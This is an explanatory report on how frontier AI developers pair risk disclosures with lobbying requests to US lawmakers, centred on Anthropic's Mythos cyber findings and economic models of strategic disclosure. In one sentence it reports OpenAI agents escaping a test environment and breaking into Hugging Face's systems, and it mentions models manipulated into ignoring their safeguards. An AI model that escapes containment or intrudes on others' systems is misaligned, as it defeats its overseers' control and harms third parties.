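# How frontier AI developers present risk findings to lawmakers together with policy requests

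## What these briefings are and who takes part

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They regularly tell US legislators what their tests and incidents show about the dangers of these models, and at the same time ask for laws that affect their business. In early June 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to discuss AI with administration officials and lawmakers of both parties. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 under which developers can give the government a new model for up to 30 days of cybersecurity evaluation before release. OpenAI had backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government.

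A risk disclosure is a developer's statement about a danger, a dangerous capability, misuse or an incident. A policy request is what the developer asks government to do, or not to do, in the same briefing or campaign. The two also appear together in print. On *Policy*, the web page that sets out its positions, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems, web browsers and open-source software. Further down the page, the company asks for strict export controls on chips, quicker permits for power plants, and safety testing by every developer of the most capable models. It cites its "front-row seat" to the technology as its authority to advise on these matters.

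Developers can properly present a risk finding and a policy request together, because whoever finds a hazard is often well placed to propose a remedy, and most legislators would rather hear about both than about the hazard alone. But the company also stands to gain or lose from the remedy, and legislators often have no other source of information about the hazard.

### Developers, members and aides

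Lawmakers' regular contact at a company is its government-affairs team, whose lobbyists have often worked for Congress. Anthropic named seven lobbyists in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs, worked for the House Financial Services Committee from 2007 to 2012, according to Legilist, a site that republishes lobbying data. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company's policy team included former Republican staff and former Biden administration officials, and that the hiring of the Biden officials had irritated the Trump White House. Companies also hire outside firms. OpenAI paid Miller Strategies in early 2026.

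The technical staff who ran a test or reconstructed an incident join when a meeting focuses on that finding. They usually also contribute to the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. If a lobbyist tells a senator that a model finds software flaws, the engineer answers questions about how often it finds them, with what tools and with how much human help.

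Developers brief members of Congress or, more often, their aides, many of whom cover AI along with several other subjects. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members. In November a group of House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. The caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

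Industry is on that list because outsiders can't run an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. The developer's staff also design most of the internal tests and choose which results to publish, and the company owns the logs when something goes wrong inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the controlled environment of an internal test and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could examine the intrusion on its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents were supposed to be doing and how they got out.

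The Mythos finding shows that a developer's report can influence federal policy. Anthropic gave the model only a restricted release in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model's reported ability to find software vulnerabilities still led the White House, which had favored deregulation, to consider for the first time government review of the most capable models before release. The order Trump signed made the review voluntary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before public release, so the government does not depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it, though it still needs their consent to test the models.

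### The channels

Developers reach legislators and officials through six main channels. These channels differ in how much becomes public, which is what matters to an outsider who wants to check a claim later.

| Channel | How it works | What the public can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | Company staff meet members or aides in private | Nothing |
| Memo | The company sends an office a written account of a finding, a request or both | Nothing, unless someone releases or leaks it |
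| Testimony | A company witness makes a statement to a committee and answers questions | The written statement and the hearing record |
| Question for the record | A legislator sends the witness a written question after the hearing | The question and the answer |
| Agency comment | The company responds to a department's call for views on a rule or plan | The full text, as a rule |
| Draft bill | The company turns its request into legislative language for selected offices | Nothing, unless someone releases or leaks it |

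A draft bill is the most specific form a request can take, and Anthropic provided a recent example. It had spent months advocating a set of proposals for governing the most powerful models. According to Cimino, federal policymakers then wanted to know what these would look like as a bill, and the company shared a draft with "a small number of congressional offices". The blogger thezvi quotes this account at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects much of it. Someone passed a version to the press in October 2026, which put the company, which had a reputation as the safety-minded developer, on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. If Cimino is right, legislators asked for the text. That is quite normal in Washington, so it is not always possible to distinguish a company pressing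 its request from an office seeking help. Without the leak, voters and rival companies would have had only the published proposals to argue about.

### What developers ask for

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told the Financial Times that AI resembles semiconductors in export controls, power or telecoms in construction, defense in procurement and social media in liability, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). His comparison covers much of what developers want from Congress. The requests that most often accompany risk disclosures concern export controls, electricity, preemption and liability.

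Chip export controls are US limits on selling advanced AI processors abroad, mainly to China. Anthropic wants stricter controls and protection against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, sometimes in violation of the other developer's terms of use. Nvidia, which makes the chips, lobbied for looser controls and in December 2025 won permission to sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers.

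Developers ask for faster approval of power plants and long-distance transmission lines to supply the data centers that train and run their models, while legislators also want to know who will pay. Anthropic has promised to cover the electricity price increases its own data centers cause, and in the third quarter of 2026 it lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill that would make data center developers pay for the power, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

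Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Floor preemption, a milder version, overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. Developers differ on preemption, and a company's position can depend heavily on what the federal law would contain. In May 2025, Albergotti reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

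Liability requests concern what a company owes when its product or conduct causes harm. The usual request is for a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company if it has met stated conditions. In October 2026, AI companies took a more unusual request to Congress and federal regulators, for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that competitors could slow development together. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

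### What the lobbying filings reveal

Anthropic reported $2.11 million in federal lobbying spending for July to September 2026 and OpenAI reported $1.53 million, both company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly spending had risen from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put its total for the first half of 2026 at more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Including the third quarter, Anthropic's total for the first nine months of 2026 was about $5.6 million and OpenAI's was about $3.8 million.

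Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta alone reported $5.9 million for the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter at $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. That difference makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it does not obviously explain why POGO's total exceeds the sum of the filings, so the total from the filings is safer to use.

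The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes these sums public. Each quarter, a company with its own lobbyists estimates its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, lists the issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, and names those lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 covers seven issue areas, from defense to health care. It lists contacts with the House, the Senate, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It also includes three bills on chip exports: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

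The form omits what anyone said, the dates of the meetings, the members and aides who attended, and any documents that changed hands. It does not require a company to state whether it supports a bill, so listing an issue does not prove support or opposition. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point. Anthropic's support for strict chip controls, for example, appears in its public statements rather than in the form. The second-quarter report is even vaguer on preemption. It does not use the word, and the nearest entry is "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

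The form also has no place for a risk finding. If a lobbyist told a senator's aide about the vulnerabilities that Mythos found and then asked for tighter chip controls, the filing would contain one entry on cybersecurity and another on export controls, with nothing to connect them.

The Act does not cover all contact with lawmakers. It defines a lobbyist as someone for whom lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client, so a researcher or chief executive who briefs a handful of offices may never be named in disclosures. Committee testimony and written answers to a legislator's specific question do not count as lobbying contacts. These tend to leave a public text when they are part of a hearing, but a private briefing by an engineer may leave no public record.

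### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. States have passed many AI laws, and three have enacted laws specifically for frontier developers: California with S.B. 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with S.B. 315. According to CSIS, all three require developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks, take measures against them and publish a safety framework, though developers may redact parts of it. Illinois also requires outside evaluation.

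The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national rule in place of such laws but has had trouble getting one. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denies certain federal broadband funds to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

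The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers of very large models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version with floor preemption. Obernolte has not yet signed on to her changes.

The November 2026 midterm elections changed the prospects of all these requests. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, along with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Chip controls may pass sooner, because House leaders of both parties support adding restrictions to the annual defense bill that Congress is now finishing.

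Democrats have also signaled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Federal Trade Commission has already sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for information about such incidents. Committee chairs can also issue subpoenas, and from January the new chairs could use them to demand test results and logs. So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves which of these to share and how.

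## How an internal finding becomes a briefing with a request attached

A risk finding usually takes six steps to get from a laboratory to a bill. A company's staff run a test or investigate an incident. They write up findings about a new model in a system card and findings about misuse in a threat report. The company chooses what to show lawmakers, presents it in a briefing or testimony, and makes its request. Finally, congressional or company staff draft legislative text. The finding gets shorter and easier to act on at each step. The method, the number of trials, the test conditions and the tests the model failed tend to drop out, because an aide in a short meeting has little use for them.

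Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Public documents cover every step by which the company's cyber findings on that model became briefings, except the briefings themselves.

### The test and the system card

The system card Anthropic published with the model covers several tests of hacking ability and gives the most detail on one involving Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of crashes in it, and Mozilla had since fixed the flaws behind them. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 categories of these crashes and told it to build an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a machine run an attacker's commands. The model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory. It got five attempts per category, 250 in all, and could earn half credit for partial control and full credit for running arbitrary code.

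This was easier than attacking a real user. Mythos worked on the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox, which normally separates a compromised page from the rest of the computer, and it started from crashes that another model had already found. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two bugs, so a high success rate does not mean that Mythos could exploit most of what it saw. Anthropic therefore ran a second version without crashes from those two bugs, and Mythos still outperformed the earlier models. Overall, Mythos exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. This count is a better measure of what the model can do than the success rate over 250 attempts, though it sounds less impressive.

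The card reports that outside partners tested an early version of Mythos on simulated networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no frontier model had done before. The simulations lacked active defenses, so the card limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security. The card also reports that Mythos failed a simulation of operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. It calls these results a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests of the model.

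When Anthropic wrote the card, it added its interpretation that the model was a "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws, and its decision to restrict access to selected industry and open-source partners under a program called Project Glasswing. The card omits the logs and gives readers scores, charts and a few observations from transcripts. The model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software later drew attention in Washington, but the card's cyber chapter gives no count of these flaws and refers readers to a blog post.

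### Where the "thousands" come from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked Mythos to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those Claude had ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human contractors checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

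In the post, Carlini and colleagues claim to have found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the few they describe. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports, agreeing exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent and coming within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues write that they cannot be certain how severe the remaining flaws are. They estimate that if the same agreement held, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

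So the famous number is partly an extrapolation. The reviewers agreed often enough to make it reasonable, but the team sent them the bugs it considered most severe, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes of some unreleased findings, which outsiders can use later to confirm that the documents existed in April and have not changed.

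Other numbers in the post could mislead if quoted alone. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Anthropic had made about a thousand such runs for just under $20,000, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. They also report that Mythos built working Firefox exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If the post and the system card describe the same run, Mythos succeeded in 72 percent of 250 attempts.

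### The closed briefings

Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported on April 16 that Anthropic had briefed the Trump administration early. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said it covered opportunities for collaboration and the challenges of AI. What Amodei presented and what he asked for remain unknown.

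On April 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) cites a committee aide who described both briefings as classified. The briefings covered the companies' recent models, their consequences for critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

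The public knows only the topics, not which numbers the companies presented, which caveats they included or whether they made a request. An aide worried about power plants or waterworks would want to know that Mythos had failed the industrial systems test, but nobody outside the room can tell whether the staff heard this.

According to *Anthropic to brief Homeland Security on Mythos AI cyber model*, a closed session for the committee's members on May 13 was expected to cover the model's capabilities, its national security implications and "policy considerations", which suggests that the finding and policy were to be discussed in the same meeting. The article names the expected presenters as Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy.

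Two people who attended described the session in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live. A committee aide left convinced that federal agencies needed access to the most advanced US models to find and patch flaws before adversaries exploited them. The other attendee said that members of both parties wanted to preserve the US advantage in AI, "which basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Both conclusions suit Anthropic, which was already working to get agencies access to the model and wants strict chip controls. But neither account establishes that the company asked for anything during the session, and members may have raised both points themselves.

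A live demonstration lets legislators see a capability for themselves, which a system card cannot do. It is normally a single run on a target the presenter picked, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. Members can react strongly. In April, committee members attended another briefing, on models that had been manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. Axios does not attribute that briefing to either company. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he saw "very scary", and Andy Ogles of Tennessee said Congress was "light years behind".

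Several senior members missed the May session, including Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat, was to hear about it from her staff, who would condense the finding further. Ogles told CyberScoop that he planned a hearing related to Mythos.

A closed meeting between Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and members of the same committee is less well documented. AInauten's *Scoop*, an undated summary on an aggregator site, reports friendly talks centered on distillation and export controls. If that is accurate, the committee discussed one of Anthropic's main policy requests directly with the company, but the summary does not specify what Clark asked for.

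### The request and the bill

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly attached the finding to a request for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which states that Mythos "discovered thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including in every major operating system and browser". The paper omits the 198 reviewed reports and the uncertainty about severity. Reviewers may have confirmed many more flaws between April and June, which would better support the unqualified claim, but the paper gives no newer count.

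Anthropic then asks that the government have legal authority to block or deter deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

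The cyber finding supports some of these requests better than others. Thousands of unpatched flaws are a direct reason to harden widely used software and help the operators of critical infrastructure, which Anthropic also recommends. The case for a power to block models also assumes that some developer would release a dangerous model if nobody stopped it, and that officials could recognize such a model in time. Anthropic restricted Mythos without being ordered to, though it can fairly argue that a rival might not do the same.

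The request also covers biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research, each of which needs its own evidence. In the April system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos did not cross its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The June text lists automated research among the dangers without mentioning that conclusion.

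The clearest link between the finding and a bill comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, she and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill with preemption. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to support it.

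Her other statements are consistent with this but weaker. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that Mythos had "demonstrated in an instant" that AI brings enormous risk. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), she refers to growing threats to national security, safety and jobs but names no model. A week later, a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan quoted her on "newer and more powerful models", again without naming one.

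The announcement probably influenced Trahan, but she had pressed technology companies for transparency for years. She also told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only with "the strongest possible federal standard". She does not appear in any account of the closed briefings, and she sits on a different committee, Energy and Commerce. The public announcement may have been enough for the finding to reach a bill without a private briefing. By then the finding no longer included its numbers, and Trahan used "Mythos" in her interview simply as shorthand for risk.

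Legislative text adds definitions, duties and penalties. The finding helped to produce a draft bill that gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft would make large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, and hire licensed outside organizations to assess them, which overlaps with Anthropic's requests for transparency and independent evaluation. But Anthropic also wanted a power to block models, which went beyond any proposal then before Congress. The draft would also preempt state laws on model development for three years, and Anthropic opposed preemption under any federal law weaker than its own framework.

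### Lobbying as a subsidy to allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, explains lobbying as help for legislators who already share the lobbyist's goals, whereas people often assume that lobbyists either buy votes or change minds. Members of Congress care about more issues than they have the time and staff to pursue. If a lobbyist gives an office analysis, political intelligence and draft language on one of those issues, the member can make progress on it with less effort, and so does more about it without having changed any opinion. In the paper's model, a legislator divides limited effort between goals, and the lobbyist's help works like a matching grant toward one of them. Legislators who oppose that goal have no use for the help, because they don't want to spend effort on it.

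The theory predicts that a developer will mostly brief members who already share its aim and can act on it, such as committee chairs and the sponsors of relevant bills. A member who considers the risk hype would get fewer visits. The theory also predicts that briefings will make friendly members more active rather than win over hostile ones.

The known facts about the Mythos briefings fit this account reasonably well. The House Homeland Security Committee had already held hearings on AI and national security, and its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was hosting private roundtables with technology executives. If congressional offices asked to see Anthropic's proposals as a bill, as the company maintains, the draft that leaked in October was a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense.

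Yet the committee's jurisdiction would explain the choice just as well, since a company with a cybersecurity finding would go there whatever the members thought. Anthropic also briefed the executive branch even though the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk, which suggests that it did not brief only allies. Trahan fits the theory in part, because she already favored more oversight. But if Mythos changed her view of how dangerous AI is, or of how much preemption she could accept, that would count as persuasion. A list of the offices that Anthropic did not brief would help settle the matter, but lobbying filings don't include one.

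If the theory is right, it also helps explain why caveats disappear. Offices that already want the bill have little reason to ask how many of the vulnerabilities a human has checked, and the skeptical offices that would ask are less likely to get the briefing.

### What businesses cite in public comments

Comments to federal agencies can be studied in a way that closed briefings, which leave almost no text, cannot. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 AI-related dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each had led to some government response. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass-campaign duplicates and unusable attachments. They extracted citations with a language model, checked its output against hand-labeled documents,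 and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society organizations 2.3 times as many. Businesses also relied mostly on websites and cited far less research and law. This counts against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation toward their own interests by overwhelming an agency with technical material. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone work this way. Companies may instead rely on their reputation and experience, or keep their most persuasive evidence for private meetings, which the study could not observe.

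Citing one's own work is common in every group, but just 38 of 779 commenters made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up 75 of the 117 citations businesses made to their own research, or 64.1 percent, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

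In Tran and colleagues' breakdown, 40.3 percent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses stand out only in their preference for preprints, which the researchers present as a pattern for further study.

The study is a limited guide to congressional briefings. It covers comments submitted to agencies, which anyone can read and answer, and its business category includes far more than frontier developers. It did not examine what each citation was used to argue or whether any of them influenced a regulator. Its count of self-citations depends on records of where authors work, which are more complete for research papers than for websites. The count may well miss cases where a developer cites its own system card or blog post,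 as Anthropic could with Mythos.

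## What a disclosure is worth when the discloser has a stake

An aide who hears a warning in a closed briefing usually can't repeat the test behind it, but she can still work out roughly how much to believe it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen and buyers, or managers and shareholders, rather than developers and legislators.

In an invented briefing, a developer called Larkfield tells a House aide that its newest model can take over the control system of a small water utility with little human help. Larkfield asks for a law that would make every developer pass a federal test for this ability before releasing a model. Larkfield already has the staff and safeguards to pass and its smaller rivals don't, so the law would help it even if the danger were slight. All figures about Larkfield below are also invented.

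### How far a warning should move belief

Before the briefing, the aide thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is serious. To update that estimate, she needs to judge how likely Larkfield would be to give this warning if the risk were serious, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the warning is as evidence.

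Suppose Larkfield would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.1 if it were not. The aide starts with a 20 percent belief that the risk is real, so in 100 such cases it is real in 20, and Larkfield warns in 18 of them. It also warns in 8 of the other 80. So 18 of its 26 warnings are right, and the aide's belief should rise to 69 percent. In odds, she starts at 1 to 4 and multiplies by 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, to get 9 to 4.

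Now suppose Larkfield wants the law badly enough to warn with probability 0.6 even when there is no serious risk. It still gives 18 correct warnings but now also gives 48 false ones, so her belief should rise only to 27 percent. Larkfield is as likely as before to warn when the danger is real, but its warning has lost most of its value because it would probably have warned even if there were no serious risk.

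But 27 percent is still more than 20, so a warning can be both positioning and evidence. It would be worthless only if Larkfield were equally likely to give it whether or not it was true. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) calls such a signal "neutral" because it leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, whatever they were.

The calculation also helps show why two people disagree. A skeptical colleague who starts at 5 percent should go to 32 percent if the ratio is 9, but only to 7 percent if it is 1.5. The two aides may agree entirely about Larkfield's honesty and still reach very different estimates because their starting estimates differed, and arguing about the company's motives won't close that gap.

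A motive to exaggerate matters only to the extent that it produces false warnings. Larkfield may want the law very much and still rarely give a false warning if it expects an outside laboratory to repeat its test next month.

Nobody knows the 0.9 or the 0.6. A real developer has given only a handful of comparable warnings, about different dangers, and few have been confirmed or refuted. The aide can partly address this by using a range. If she thinks the chance of a false warning from Larkfield is between 0.3 and 0.6, she should be between 27 and 43 percent confident that the warning is true, which may be precise enough to decide whether to ask for another meeting. She also needs separate evidence about the remedy, because even if she were certain that the model can attack a water utility, a federal test before release might not be the best response.

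### Claims that nobody can check

So far the aide has treated Larkfield's habits as fixed, but the company chooses its words knowing that she will discount them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what an interested party can convey in that situation. Later economists call such communication cheap talk when the listener cannot verify the claims and making them has no direct consequences for the speaker.

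We can model the severity of the risk as a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Larkfield knows this number. Legislators choose a response on the same scale and want it to match the severity, while Larkfield wants a response higher than the severity by a fixed amount, called its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response chosen and the one it wanted.

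Exactly honest reporting would not last in this setting. If legislators believed its numbers, Larkfield, with a bias of 0.1, would report a risk of 0.3 as 0.4. Legislators would learn to subtract 0.1, so Larkfield would add more, and soon legislators could learn nothing from the numbers.

Larkfield can still report broad categories credibly, because exaggerating would mean moving up a whole category, which may bring a stronger response than even Larkfield wants. With a bias of 0.1, it can credibly use two grades, "low" for risks below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. Legislators respond to each grade with its midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true risk is exactly 0.3, Larkfield wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie about the grade.

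In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that the cutoffs must make each grade wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If b is the bias and w is the width of the lowest grade, N grades have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b. This total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so N grades are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

| Bias | Most grades possible | Cutoffs | Legislators' responses | Reduction in expected squared error |
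|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.5 | 0% |

If a company gives every risk the same grade, legislators learn nothing from its disclosures. Using just two grades reduces their expected error by almost two thirds, so an aide would be wrong to ignore a company because it tends to favor action.

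The grades are also widest at the top. With a bias of 0.02, the lowest grade covers only 0.04 of the scale and the highest covers 0.36. A developer that wants a stronger response can therefore communicate low risks more precisely than high ones. If Larkfield's risk is 0.95, legislators can't distinguish it from a risk of 0.65, so their response won't exceed 0.82. As Wolitzky points out, both sides do better on average when messages are more informative, so Larkfield's bias also harms Larkfield.

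Some lobbyists want a bill to pass whatever the risk is. Wolitzky notes that a sender who always wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question can't say anything informative about it, but may still be able to make a credible comparison. In one example, a seller has two goods of unknown value, and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller says only which is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. The buyer can believe the seller, who doesn't care which good is sold. An aide could likewise ask Larkfield whether water utilities or hospitals are in more danger, rather than how bad the danger is. Wolitzky cautions that even a slight preference between the answers could undo the result, and a developer whose proposed test covers only water utilities would have such a preference.

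The model fits real briefings badly. In it, legislators know the company's bias, but real legislators may not even know which customers or rivals the bill would affect. Catastrophe and harmlessness are also equally likely in the model, which few people believe of any particular risk. And developers make some claims in documents that outsiders can partly check. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) combines a channel where the sender can misreport without penalty with one where misreporting is penalized, which is closer to a private briefing alongside a published system card.

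Developers also decide what to investigate. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender must first choose what to investigate and spend resources doing so. In the modified model, the sender reports everything they learn. If developers behave like this, an aide should worry less about vague summaries and more about the tests a company decided not to run.

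### Findings that a company can prove but may withhold

Larkfield could give the aide its test logs and let a government laboratory confirm them. The company could then still withhold the result, but it could no longer lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes unverifiable talk and verifiable disclosure as the two main branches of the theory of strategic communication.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains verifiable disclosure with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may stay silent or be vague about the number, but he may not lie. If he says there are at least six, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller knows she will reason this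 way, so he states the true number.

The same logic applies to Larkfield if the aide knows it has run the test. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and a higher score means more danger and more support for the law. If she assumed a silent company's score was 0.5 on average, Larkfield would show her any score above that. Silence would then mean a score below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so Larkfield would also show her any score above 0.25. The same reasoning repeats until Larkfield would show her every score above zero.

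Milgrom reaches the same result in what he calls a persuasion game, using essentially the argument of a 1980 working paper by Grossman, which he credits. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. Neither result depends on competition, and Grossman considers a monopolist whose customers will never deal with it again. If Grossman is right, a legal duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

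Milgrom's result depends on the audience knowing that there is something to disclose. He acknowledges that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggests relaxing this assumption but doesn't pursue it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price. In his best-known explanation, investors don't know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

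Suppose there is an even chance that Larkfield has a result. In 500 of 1,000 such cases, it has none, and the aide's best guess for those is 0.5. In the other 500, it has a result and hides it if the score is low. The cutoff settles at about 0.41, which is also the average over all the silent cases, so a company with a score exactly at the cutoff gains nothing by disclosing it. Larkfield hides about 207 of the 500 results.

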